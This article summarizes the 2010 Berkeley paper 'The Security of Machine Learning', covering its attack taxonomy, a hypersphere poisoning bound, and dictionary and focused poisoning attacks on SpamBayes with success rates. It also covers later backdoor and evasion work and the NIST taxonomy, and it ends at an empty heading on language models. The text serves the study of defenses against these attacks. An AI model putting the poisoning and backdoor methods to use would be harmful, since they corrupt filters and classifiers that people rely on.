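# "The Security of Machine Learning" (Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar, 2010)

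## The 2010 paper and the 2006 paper it expanded

*The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), by Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Anthony D. Joseph and J. D. Tygar, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, is about how an attacker can make a machine learning system fail. Machine learning here means software that derives its rules from examples. Spam filters and network intrusion detectors use it because the rules can change as spam and intrusions change. But anyone who can send the system examples, including an attacker, has some influence over its rules. Barreno and his colleagues classify these attacks, survey the published ones, try two new ones on a working spam filter and test a defense.

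The paper appeared on pages 121 to 148 of a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* edited by Pavel Laskov and Richard Lippmann. In the issue's call for papers, *CfP*, Laskov (2008) set a deadline of 31 March 2008 and required authors to significantly revise or extend any previously published work. The journal received the manuscript on 8 April 2008, accepted a revised version on 15 April 2010, put it online that May and printed it in the November 2010 issue. Much of the paper's framework already existed in 2008. Barreno's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (May 2008), sets out an early version and cites an April 2008 technical report with the same title as the journal paper.

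The paper takes its structure from computer security, where evaluating a system is a continual three-step process. The evaluator determines the classes of attack the system faces, tests how well it withstands them, and then strengthens it against them. The paper follows these steps in order and applies them to the spam filter at the end. Barreno and colleagues warn that their work on the third step is "more tentative" than the rest.

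Tygar was the senior figure in this line of work. He was a professor of computer science and information management at Berkeley, where he co-founded a research group on secure machine learning in 2004, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Justin Douglas Tygar*. He chaired Barreno's dissertation committee and co-wrote every main paper in the series. These include a sequel, Huang, Joseph and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which grew out of a talk he gave in 2010. A book of the same title followed in 2019. Tygar died unexpectedly on 16 January 2020.

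### Classifiers, errors and stationarity

The systems at issue are classifiers, programs that use a rule learned from labeled examples to sort inputs into classes, here harmful and benign. For a spam filter, the inputs are emails, and the examples (the training data) are older emails labeled spam or "ham", the field's word for legitimate email.

Harmful inputs are the positive class and benign inputs are the negative class, as in a medical test. A false positive is therefore a ham message that the filter labels as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it labels as ham and lets through. False positives make the user miss messages they wanted, and enough of them will lead the user to abandon the filter, which lets all the spam through as well.

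Training is a search through a set of candidate rules for the one that scores best on the examples. Barreno and colleagues write the search like this:

f* = the rule f that minimizes Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

In the spam case, x is an email, y is its true label and f(x) is the label that the rule f gives it. The loss ℓ is a penalty for getting the label wrong, and Σ adds up the losses over all the training emails. The loss stands in for the real consequences of an error, which are usually hard to write down exactly. The second term, which statisticians call regularization, penalizes complicated rules. In it, ρ(f) measures how complex f is, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Without this term, the search could settle on a lookup table that stores each training email with its label. Such a table makes no errors on the training data but can't label a new email.

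A low total loss on old emails is useful only if new emails resemble the old ones. The usual assumption is stationarity, which means that the training data and later data come from the same distribution, so the same kinds of message appear with the same frequencies. Performance on the training data can then serve as a proxy for performance on new emails.

An attacker can break the assumption by changing either the training data or the data that comes later. Spammers change the later data when they reword their messages after the filter has finished training. They change the training data when their messages end up among the examples, and this can work even if every message is labeled correctly. Suppose an attacker sends spam full of ordinary office vocabulary. The recipient correctly marks it as spam, and minimizing the sum of losses now favors a rule that treats office vocabulary as a sign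 of spam. The minimization has worked as designed, but the training sample no longer represents future mail.

Data can also drift without an adversary, and researchers have studied learning when training and test data differ. That work may not help much here, because a defender facing an adversary has to allow for a specific worst-case difference, as Kloft and Laskov (2010) point out in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Barreno and colleagues call analyzing and strengthening learning methods when stationarity fails "the crux of the secure learning problem".

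### The 2006 conference paper

Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar, with Russell Sears, presented their first classification of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* at a computer security conference in Taipei in March 2006. Nelson's publication list at the University of Tübingen records it as an invited paper.

Others had already studied attacks on learning systems. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, dates the first seminal work to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied how a few careful changes to a spam message could fool a simple filter. It credits the "famous" 2006 paper with a broader view that included attacks during training as well as after it. The 2006 paper traces the theory to Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who proved in 1993 that a learner that has to keep its error rate below ε will in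 general fail once an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training data, which is about 9% for a target of 10% errors.

The running example in the 2006 paper was a network intrusion detection system, a program that watches traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. The paper used "intrusion" for an action aimed at a computer and "attack" for one aimed at the learner that guards the computer. An attacker might mis-train the detector to let a particular intrusion through, or might cause so many errors that the administrators turn it off. Continuous retraining relaxes the stationarity assumption, since the detector can follow changes in traffic. But it also gives the attacker ongoing opportunities to shape those changes, and a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

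Besides sorting attacks along three axes, the authors proposed several defenses, in a section they described as "speculative work", and left their effectiveness to future research. They also discussed how much a defender can expect to keep secret. A detector that trains separately at each site sees little data and cannot learn about a new intrusion until it appears there. One that shares its rules across many sites adapts faster, but an adversary with access to a public copy can test intrusions on it in advance. The paper closes with open problems, including whether anyone can bound the information a learner leaks and whether game theory could suggest a way to retrain without an endless arms race.

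### The sphere theorem

The paper's one theorem concerns an outlier detector, which learns what normal data look like and flags everything else. Barreno and colleagues chose a deliberately naive detector so that they could analyze it exactly. It averages its training points to find the center of a sphere with a fixed radius R, in as many dimensions as the data have measurements, and flags any point outside the sphere as an anomaly. The detector retrains from time to time, moving the center to the new average. As a precaution, it adds a new point to the training data only if the point falls inside the current sphere.

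The attacker wants the detector to accept a goal point G, say an intrusion packet, that currently lies outside its sphere. The attacker can send points on the edge of the sphere instead of G itself, which the detector would flag and leave out of the training data. The best place is where the straight line from the center to G crosses the surface, because the detector still accepts a point there, and no other accepted point pulls the average further toward G. At the next retraining the sphere shifts a little toward G, and the attacker places the next points on the new edge. This goes on until the sphere covers G.

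How many points does that take? Suppose the sphere rests on N honest points and the attacker adds one point per retraining. The first attack point is one of N + 1, so it moves the average by R/(N + 1). The second moves it by R/(N + 2), and so on. Each point is less effective than the last, because the attacker's own earlier points now weigh the center down. After M attack points the center has moved a distance, counted in radii, of

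D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M)

This sum is less than ln((N + M)/N), and solving for M gives the bound in the paper:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 honest points in place, an attacker needs at least about 1,700 attack points to move the sphere by one radius, 6,400 to move it by two, and 19,000 to move it by three. The number depends on the distance relative to the radius, so moving a smaller sphere the same distance takes more attack points.

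An attacker who wants to move the sphere quickly needs more attack points. The authors calculated how many for a detector that starts with no honest data, where the first attack point shifts the sphere by a full radius. To move it three radii in four rounds of retraining, the attacker needs 27 points, placed in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. With ten rounds the bound falls to about ten points, and with unlimited time it approaches e², a little over seven. Compared with 19,000, these figures show how much of the protection comes from honest data already present before the attack.

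The theorem assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data. Both assumptions favor the attacker. Honest traffic would pull the center back and add weight to it, so in practice an attack would presumably take more points than the bound requires. The authors suggested adding such traffic to the model as an extension.

Most of the result depends on another assumption that favors the defender, which is that the detector never discards a point. Kloft and Laskov credit the exponential bound to a companion workshop paper that Nelson and Joseph presented in June 2006, and they asked what happens when the detector keeps only a fixed number n of points. Under the simplest replacement rule they consider, the detector removes one point's worth of weight at the current center whenever a new point comes in. Each attack point then moves the center by R/n, however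 many came before it. Moving the sphere D radii therefore takes nD points. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is 3,000 points instead of 19,000, and the gap widens quickly with distance.

Unlimited memory also has a drawback for the defender, because a detector that weighs all its past data equally is slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, which is the reason for retraining it. Kloft and Laskov restored a guarantee by assuming that the attacker controls no more than a fixed share of the traffic. There can then be a strict upper limit on how far the sphere will move, and their experiments on real web traffic and real exploits agreed closely with their bounds. The reassuring 2006 result thus depends on unlimited memory, which a working detector is unlikely to have, and the protection has to come from outside the learning algorithm.

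### From 2006 to 2010

In April 2008, between the two papers, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues presented *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a study of the popular open-source spam filter SpamBayes, at a workshop in San Francisco. They assumed that the attacker can control some of the victim's training data, which they called the contamination assumption, and showed that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. They also tested a first version of the defense that the journal paper develops, RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), which discards training examples that make the classifier measurably worse.

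The journal paper used this work as its case study, and spam replaced intrusion detection as the main example. The change came late, since Barreno's dissertation still illustrated the classes of attack with an intrusion detector, under names such as "the intrusion foretold", which became "the spam foretold" in the journal paper. The 2010 paper also added a formal game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses how to produce data, and the resulting errors determine each side's losses. It then surveyed earlier attacks by other researchers and placed them within the classification. The penalty term λρ(f), which the 2006 paper had proposed as a defense, became part of the description of ordinary training.

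The 2010 paper dropped the sphere analysis, which reappeared in 2019 as "Attacking a Hypersphere Learner", a chapter of a book by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues. In effect, the paper replaced a proof about a toy detector with measurements on a filter that people used. This made the danger far more concrete but left the paper without a guarantee of its own against any attack. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns what an adversary could do and an experiment records only what happened in the cases tried. That objection applies more to the paper's tests of defenses than to its attack experiments, since one successful attack is enough to prove that a filter is vulnerable, while a defense that stops every attack in the test may still fail against the next one.

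## Classifying an attack on a learning system

The evaluation begins with the classes of attack a system faces. To find them, Barreno and colleagues first define two security goals for a classifier. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to keep them from interfering with its normal operation. False negatives violate the integrity goal, and false positives tend to violate the availability goal.

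### The threat model

The next step is to describe what the attacker wants, knows and controls. Security researchers call this description a threat model.

Some attackers want false negatives, like the author of a virus that has to get through a filter. Others want false positives. A dishonest merchant, for example, might want an intrusion detector to block the customers of a competitor's web store. "The Security of Machine Learning" quantifies these motives by giving the attacker and the defender each a cost function, which assigns a cost to every label an input could receive. For simplicity, it assumes that whatever one side loses the other gains, though it states that its arguments extend to other costs.

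"The Security of Machine Learning" also assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and, in many cases, some or all of the training data. For instance, an attacker who eavesdrops on a network while a detector gathers its training examples sees the same traffic. This may overestimate the attacker, but erring in that direction is the usual practice in computer security.

An attacker's control over the data is usually limited. The attacker can usually create any input, but often can't choose its label, for example when people label the training data by hand. Routers may also alter network packets or change the order in which they arrive. The most important limit is the share of the training data that the attacker supplies. A learner can hardly learn anything useful if all its data come from an attacker, so "The Security of Machine Learning" mostly studies cases where the attacker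 controls only some of the data, and examines how much control is enough to defeat the learner.

### Three axes and eight classes

With the attacker described, Barreno and colleagues place the attack on three axes:

- Influence is causative if the attacker controls some of the training data, and exploratory if the attacker leaves training alone and exploits the finished classifier.
- The security violation is one of integrity if harmful inputs get through, and one of availability if the attack denies service, usually through false positives.
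- Specificity is targeted if the attacker cares about one particular input, and indiscriminate if any input from a broad class will do.

The axes are independent, so they give eight classes. The authors add that each axis is really a spectrum, specificity most of all.

"The Security of Machine Learning" illustrates the classes with four scenarios, all involving a spam filter that judges an email by its tokens (the words and other strings in it). In "the spam foretold", a causative integrity attack, a spammer prepares the filter for a future campaign. Before sending the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer sends harmless messages like "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two differ in meaning but look identical to a filter that only counts single words. If the filter trains on the harmless messages as legitimate email, it will tend to pass the pitch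 as well. The spammer must ensure that the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it is harder to make the filter treat words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra", as legitimate.

"The rogue filter" is a causative availability attack. It works like the earlier example, in which spam full of office vocabulary leads the filter to block legitimate mail. The paper's experiments on SpamBayes use attacks of this kind.

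In the "shifty spammer" example, a spammer disguises spam by changing its headers or replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms, without interfering with training. This is an exploratory integrity attack, which most researchers now call evasion. A spammer who gets no feedback can't tell whether the disguise has worked, and a heavily disguised message may bring in fewer sales.

In the last scenario, "the mistaken identity", the spammer sends a large campaign with the victim's address as the sender. The victim's inbox then fills with bounced messages, vacation replies and angry demands to stop, which bury the mail that the victim wants to read. This is an exploratory availability attack, but an odd one, because the replies aren't spam and the filter is right to let them through.

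Each scenario has a targeted and an indiscriminate version:

| Class and scenario | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity: the spam foretold | Get one particular spam through | Get any one of many variants through |
| Causative availability: the rogue filter | Block one particular legitimate message | Block much of the legitimate mail |
| Exploratory integrity: the shifty spammer | Disguise one chosen spam | Try many spams and use whichever gets through |
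| Exploratory availability: the mistaken identity | Flood one chosen inbox | Flood any of several inboxes, as in an organization |

The target in the last row is a person. A flood of replies affects the whole inbox, so the attacker can't aim it at a single message.

### What changed from 2006

The 2010 paper keeps the axes of the 2006 paper but changes the definitions on two of them. The 2006 paper defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, whether false negatives or false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. This overlapped with integrity, because getting enough intrusions past a detector also makes it useless. The 2010 definition largely separates the two by the kind of error. If poisoning makes a filter let through so much spam that its owner turns it off, the attack is on availability under the 2006 definition but on integrity under the 2010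 one, because all the errors are false negatives.

The meaning of "exploratory" also changed. In 2006, exploratory attacks were attempts to discover information about the learner by probing it or analyzing it offline. The 2010 definition covers any attack that exploits the trained classifier's errors without affecting training, and probing is one way to find those errors. The 2006 table of attacks had no entry for indiscriminate exploratory attacks on availability, while the 2010 table has an example for each of the eight classes.

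Even researchers at Berkeley did not consistently adopt the new definition of availability. A year later, Huang and colleagues, who included three of the 2010 paper's four authors, returned to the 2006 wording in their list of definitions. But their explanation below the list describes an availability violation as benign inputs "incorrectly filtered as false positives", which is the 2010 sense. Anyone comparing availability attacks across papers therefore has to check which errors each paper's definition covers.

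### The attack as a game

"The Security of Machine Learning" (2010) added a second use for the axes, which is to specify a game between the defender and the attacker. Influence determines the structure of the game, including what the attacker can choose. The other two axes determine which errors are penalized.

The game for an exploratory attack goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, for example a particular type of classifier with its loss function and regularization.
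2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the data that the classifier will face after training.
3. Training data X arrive from a distribution that the attacker does not control, and H uses them to produce a classifier f.
4. A_E takes whatever the attacker knows about X and f and produces a new distribution, from which the evaluation data E come.
5. The classifier labels E, and both sides add up the cost.

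The total cost is

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all the inputs x in E, y is the true label and C is the cost of giving x the label f(x). In the causative game the attacker also chooses a second procedure, A_T, at step 2, and the training data at step 3 come from a distribution that A_T has shaped. The attacker then influences both the classifier and the data that test it.

In a targeted integrity attack, C is high only if the filter passes the one spam message the attacker cares about. In an indiscriminate availability attack, C is high if the filter blocks any ham.

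A_E can include probing, in which the attacker sends inputs to the classifier and observes the labels. An attacker who already knows enough about the algorithm and the training data may be able to skip probing. The defender must commit to H before the attacker chooses anything, so a defense that works only while it is secret will do badly in this game.

"The Security of Machine Learning" also describes a repeated version of the game, in which both sides remember all the earlier rounds and try to keep their accumulated costs low. The paper uses the games to describe attacks and does not work out the best strategy for either player. Huang and colleagues report that other researchers have solved a related game for its equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. That game extends an earlier model by Dalvi and colleagues, in which each change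 to a message adds to the spammer's cost.

### Published attacks in each class

Barreno and colleagues sorted ten published works into their eight classes. The works included their own 2008 spam study and Kearns and Li's theorem on malicious training errors. Most of the causative attacks targeted systems that automatically generate rules for blocking computer worms.

Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a system that learns to detect worms, in two ways. Their red herring attack is a causative integrity attack. The attacker puts an irrelevant feature in every malicious sample that Polygraph trains on, so Polygraph learns to treat the feature as a necessary part of the worm. The attacker then leaves the feature out, and the worm evades detection. Their correlated outlier attack is an availability attack. It also adds irrelevant features to malicious samples, but ones that occur in normal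 traffic, so Polygraph blocks normal traffic as well.

Chung and Mok's allergy attack also causes a denial of service. Their target, Autograph, looks for machines that behave as if infected and then derives blocking rules from the traffic those machines send. The attacker's machine scans the network to look infected. It then sends packets resembling legitimate requests for some resource, and Autograph creates a rule that blocks access to that resource.

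Exploratory integrity attacks mostly work by imitating harmless input. Tan and colleagues studied an intrusion detector that examines short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). They rewrote known exploits to achieve the same result with different calls, so that every sequence short enough for the detector to examine also occurred in normal use. Wagner and Soto independently developed similar mimicry attacks on another detector. Spammers can use a similar method, the good-word attack described by Lowd and Meek and by Wittel and Wu, which adds words that are common in legitimate email and rare in spam.

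Lowd and Meek also studied how an attacker could use queries to find the least burdensome disguise that a classifier accepts. For classifiers with a linear boundary, their method works out the boundary. Huang, Nelson and others later showed that the attacker doesn't need to do this. They report that an attacker can search directly for a low-burden disguise against a broader family of classifiers, and that for linear classifiers one such search needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

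The exploratory availability category is nearly empty. The only work that "The Security of Machine Learning" lists there concerns ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system whether or not it learns. The paper suggests that an attacker who wants to deny service and has no control over training will probably find easier ways than going through the classifier. It does describe two possible attacks, however. An attacker could fake intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, so that the defense blocks that machine, or could send many emails with images to a filter that spends a long time analyzing each one.

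The survey shows that influence and security violation separate the published attacks well, but specificity hardly does. Seven of the ten works appear under both targeted and indiscriminate, because specificity describes what an attacker wants from a technique, and the same technique can often serve either purpose. Readers also can't tell from an attack's class how hard it is to carry out. A disguised exploit still has to run, and some features, such as the address of the target machine, are difficult to fake.

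### Privacy, knowledge and simulated attacks

Huang and colleagues added a third kind of security violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information. The 2010 paper had mentioned this as a direction for research, noting that how a spam filter treats certain keywords might reveal what its user's mail is about or who sends it.

"The Security of Machine Learning" also describes what attackers know and control in much more detail. In one example, a detector monitors traffic on the Abilene backbone network and flags unusual surges. An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network sends junk traffic along it during training, so that the detector comes to accept large swings there as normal. On the three axes, this is a causative, targeted integrity attack.

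An attack's success depends on things the axes leave out, such as the attacker's knowledge and patience. Experiments compared attackers who knew nothing about the traffic, attackers who could see the volume on the link where they added junk traffic, and attackers who could see the whole network, including its future traffic. When attackers who could see only the link added enough junk to raise average traffic by 10%, the detector's chance of missing the later flood rose from 3.67% to 28%. A patient attacker can start with a little junk and add more each week, so that the detector gradually learns to treat it as normal.

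The two attackers in the example also have different kinds of control over the data. The spammer can write every word of an attack email but contributes only a small share of the training mail. The network attacker can change many measurements a little but can't fully control any of them, because other people's traffic is always present.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, used the axes to set up simulated attacks. The evaluator describes the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability. The security violation and specificity define the goal, such as maximizing the share of malicious inputs that get through. Capability includes influence, how many samples the adversary can change, and which features. The evaluator then derives the adversary's best strategy from this description, builds matching training and test data, and measures how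 the classifier performs.

In one test, Biggio and colleagues trained an intrusion detector on 20,000 legitimate network packets, then mixed in increasing numbers of attack packets, which were copies of the intrusions the detector would face later. They compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the detector fits individual training examples. The closer fit did slightly better on clean data but fell behind once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, while the looser fit's performance barely changed until attack packets exceeded 30%. An ordinary test on clean data would have led to choosing the more vulnerable detector, so the example shows how describing the attacker can improve an evaluation. The result depends on the particular data, as Biggio and colleagues say of their method in general.

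### Poisoning, evasion and the NIST taxonomy

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger classification in a report also called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Much of the older scheme is still recognizable, since attacks take place during training or after deployment and the main goals are to violate availability, integrity and privacy.

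The names have changed, however, and the main headings for attacks on predictive systems are now evasion, poisoning and privacy. Poisoning corresponds roughly to causative attacks. Evasion covers only the integrity half of exploratory attacks, and much of the probing for information now comes under privacy. The NIST report's sources for the two newer terms include a 2012 paper on poisoning and a 2013 paper on evasion. Biggio was the lead author of both, and Nelson, the second author of the 2010 paper, was a co-author.

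Vassilev and colleagues do not cite the 2006 or 2010 papers, or the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues. They do cite the 2008 study of SpamBayes, and they name Biggio and Roli's 2018 history as one of the earlier classifications they built on, so the Berkeley axes seem to have reached NIST mainly through other people's work. The older scheme would still have helped NIST classify at least one earlier work. The NIST report counts Kearns and Li's work among the early evasion attacks, but that work concerns errors in training data, and the 2010 survey correctly lists it as causative.

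More attacks also now belong to the class that was nearly empty in 2010. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, which are availability attacks on neural networks that require only the ability to send queries. The 2010 suggestion of tying up a spam filter with images was an early version of this idea.

### Beyond two classes

The biggest differences from the 2010 scheme come from its restriction to two labels, harmful and benign. SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", but Barreno and colleagues argued that most systems make one fundamental distinction, such as whether the user will see a message. They left systems with more classes to future work.

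When a system has more than two classes, the kind of error no longer determines the kind of violation. If a car's vision system takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation as making a system produce the predictions that the attacker wants. This changes how some attacks are classified. "The Security of Machine Learning" treats poisoning a filter to block one particular legitimate email as a targeted availability attack. Their NIST scheme lists poisoning that changes the labels of a few chosen inputs only under integrity, as "targeted poisoning".

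In 2010, "targeted" meant that the attacker chose the input. In work on evasion, it now often means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives. This newer distinction could not arise with two labels, because only one of them is wrong for any given input.

Some later attacks fit the 2010 games well. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained classifier then assigns any image with that pattern to that class. The attacker has to act both during and after training, which the causative game allows through A_T and A_E. In the red herring attack, the attacker instead removes the planted feature after training.

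Other attacks fall outside the 2010 scheme because the attacker does more than supply data, while the influence axis covers only control over training data. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, and a malicious participant can send a harmful update directly.

Systems that generate text or images differ even more from a spam filter, because their outputs are not labels that are simply right or wrong. For these systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker, who may be the system's own user, gets around the developers' restrictions on a model's outputs.

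## Testing a spam filter by poisoning its training data

The second step of the evaluation is to test a system against the attacks it faces. Barreno and colleagues tested the spam filter SpamBayes against causative availability attacks, one of their eight classes, which poison the training data so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. Spammers were already disguising their messages to get past trained filters, and other researchers had studied those tricks in detail. Barreno and colleagues were more interested in attacks on training because only learning systems are vulnerable to them and because they could do more harm.

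Most of the experiments come from a 2008 workshop paper by Nelson and colleagues, which the 2010 paper summarizes and extends. The spam filter SpamBayes suited the experiments because it relied on learning alone. It had more than 700,000 downloads, and the filters BogoFilter and SpamAssassin used much the same learning method, though SpamAssassin combined it with other checks.

### Limits on the attacker

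The attacker in these experiments can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers. The filter always trains on attack emails as spam. An attacker who could get messages labeled as ham would find it easier to get spam past the filter, but would gain little in an attack meant to block legitimate mail.

The attack emails still have to reach the training data. Nelson and colleagues imagine an organization that retrains SpamBayes, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. If people label the mail by hand, they will label the attack emails as spam, which is what the attacker wants. Some filters retrain only on their mistakes, but the attacker might still be able to write emails that the current filter misclassifies. Nelson and colleagues assume that nobody inspects the training data and removes odd messages. This is generous to the attacker, since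 some of the attack emails contain an entire dictionary.

### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes gives each token a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score compares how often the token occurs in each kind of mail:

P = (share of spam containing the token) / (share of spam containing it + share of ham containing it)

A token found in 2% of spam and 1% of ham gets a raw score of 0.67. Raw scores are unreliable for tokens that the filter has seen only once or twice, so SpamBayes smooths them by mixing in a prior score x:

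f = (k·x + N·P) / (k + N)

Here N is the number of training emails that contain the token, and k is the strength of the prior. With x = 0.5 and k = 1, the prior counts as much as one email. A token that appears in no training emails scores 0.5, and the prior hardly affects the score of a token that appears in a hundred. This smoothing is SpamBayes's form of regularization.

To score an email, SpamBayes ignores tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and uses at most 150 of the rest, choosing those furthest from 0.5. It treats them as independent evidence and combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling the results of separate tests. It calculates separately how strongly the tokens point to spam and how strongly they point to ham. The message score is near 1 if only the evidence for spam is strong, near 0 if only the evidence for ham is strong, and near 0.5 if the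 two are balanced.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if its score is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues consider labeling a ham message unsure nearly as bad as labeling it spam, because the user has to sort through unsure messages by hand.

### Why rare words carry the attack

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, with a prior of 0.5 and a strength of 1. A colleague's surname appears in 20 of the ham emails and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0, and smoothing raises this to 0.5/21, or about 0.02.

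An attacker then sends 101 emails that contain the surname, and the filter trains on them as spam. The surname is now in 101 of 5,101 spam emails (1.98%) and still in 20 of 5,000 ham emails (0.4%). Its score jumps to 0.83. A common word that started out in 2,500 ham and 500 spam emails barely moves, because 101 more appearances in spam change little:

| Word | Ham emails with it | Spam emails with it, before the attack | Score before | Score after |
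|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen before | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Rare | 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Common | 2,500 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The attack therefore relies on words that are rare in the mailbox as a whole, such as names, project titles and technical terms. Most legitimate emails contain some of them. Before the attack, a message whose only informative words are ten words as rare as the surname scores almost exactly 0. If the attack emails include five of the ten words, the message scores 0.21 and the filter labels it "unsure". If they include all ten, it scores 0.99 and goes to the spam folder.

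Words that the attacker leaves out can become slightly less suspicious. The attack emails add to the total amount of spam, so a word that isn't in them appears in a smaller share of it. Nelson and colleagues plotted the token scores of individual emails and saw both effects, but the increases were much larger than the decreases.

### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to an attack email doesn't weaken the email's effect on the scores of its other words, and raising a token's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible token. Nobody can list every name and misspelling, so this "optimal" attack served as a benchmark for two practical versions. One used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary. The other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet,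 an early network of discussion groups. The two lists shared about 61,000 words.

The emails came from a public research collection of 92,189 messages based on the email archive of the energy company Enron. In the main test, SpamBayes trained on 10,000 of them, half spam and half ham. The 2008 paper reports that adding 101 attack emails containing the Usenet list, about 1% of the training messages, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of ham. The optimal attack soon made it label all ham as spam. The Aspell list did less damage than the Usenet list because a dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings. Barreno and colleagues still considered its 10% false positive rate high enough to make a filter unusable.

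The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. The attacker therefore supplied about 86% of all the tokens, in emails roughly 300 times as long as an ordinary one. Nelson and colleagues reply that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens. That may be true for a person looking at an inbox, but a program can easily check the length of a message. They also suggest that attackers could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this.

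### The focused attack

In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and can guess some of its words. The attack emails contain those guesses, which might include the rival's name, products and employees. These emails can be far shorter than a dictionary.

The 2008 experiments used a training set of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and 20 randomly chosen ham emails as targets. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words and sent 300 attack emails, the label changed for 60% of the targets. With half the words guessed and only 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. (The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

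Twenty targets are too few for precise percentages. The 2010 paper reports results for 200 targets, again with 5,000 training messages and half the words guessed. The effect was comparable to that of the Usenet dictionary attack. A partial guess can work because the filter learns to treat the guessed words as much stronger signs of spam, while the scores of the other words change little.

### Developers' reactions and attacks on Gmail

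Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, discussed the attacks in *interesting paper* (2008), a message to the SpamBayes mailing list. He pointed out that a 2004 technical report had described something very similar, and said he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how big the attack emails had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. He also thought RONI, the authors' defense, might be worth implementing.

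Limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each email would greatly weaken the dictionary attack. If the filter learned no more tokens from an attack email than from an ordinary one, the attacker would need about 300 emails to cover the Usenet list once, and about 30,000 to match the effect of the original 101 attack emails. The limit would do little against the focused attack, which needs only the words of one message.

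By 2018 there was clear evidence that spammers do try to poison filters, though by a different method. In *Attacks against machine learning*, published that year, Elie Bursztein of Google wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say how much effect they had.

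These spammers wanted spam to get through, so their attacks were integrity attacks. They also controlled labels, which the Berkeley experiments had ruled out. Bursztein also describes the opposite kind of attack, in which people abuse feedback systems to get a competitor's legitimate content classified as abusive. This is closer to the aim of the focused attack, but it uses false reports instead of planted words.

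### What share of the data an attacker needs

Barreno and colleagues measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, as earlier theorists had. In Kearns and Li's theorem, the limit on this percentage is ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the target error rate, so it is about 9% when ε is 10%. The attacker in the theorem can give the poisoned examples any content and any label.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a filter trains on 1,000 honest emails, including 100 copies of a newsletter labeled ham, and an attacker adds 100 identical copies labeled spam. Nothing in the data shows which label is honest, and if the filter learns the wrong one, it will misclassify 10% of future mail. Collecting ten times as much data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the tie is then 1,000 to 1,000. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*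 states that the limit applies "irrespective to sample complexity", meaning however many examples the learner has. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still cites the result for the principle that the share of corrupted data essentially sets a minimum error rate.

SpamBayes made far more errors than this minimum. Rearranged, the formula implies that an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error rate of about 1% on any learner. The Usenet attack, with about 1% of the messages, caused errors on 36% of ham, or 18% of all mail if half of it is ham. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the way SpamBayes learns, including the fact that it can learn 90,000 words from one email. This leaves room for better defenses, although Kearns and Li showed that a learner can reach the minimum only for some classes of problem.

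### Fixed numbers of documents in language models

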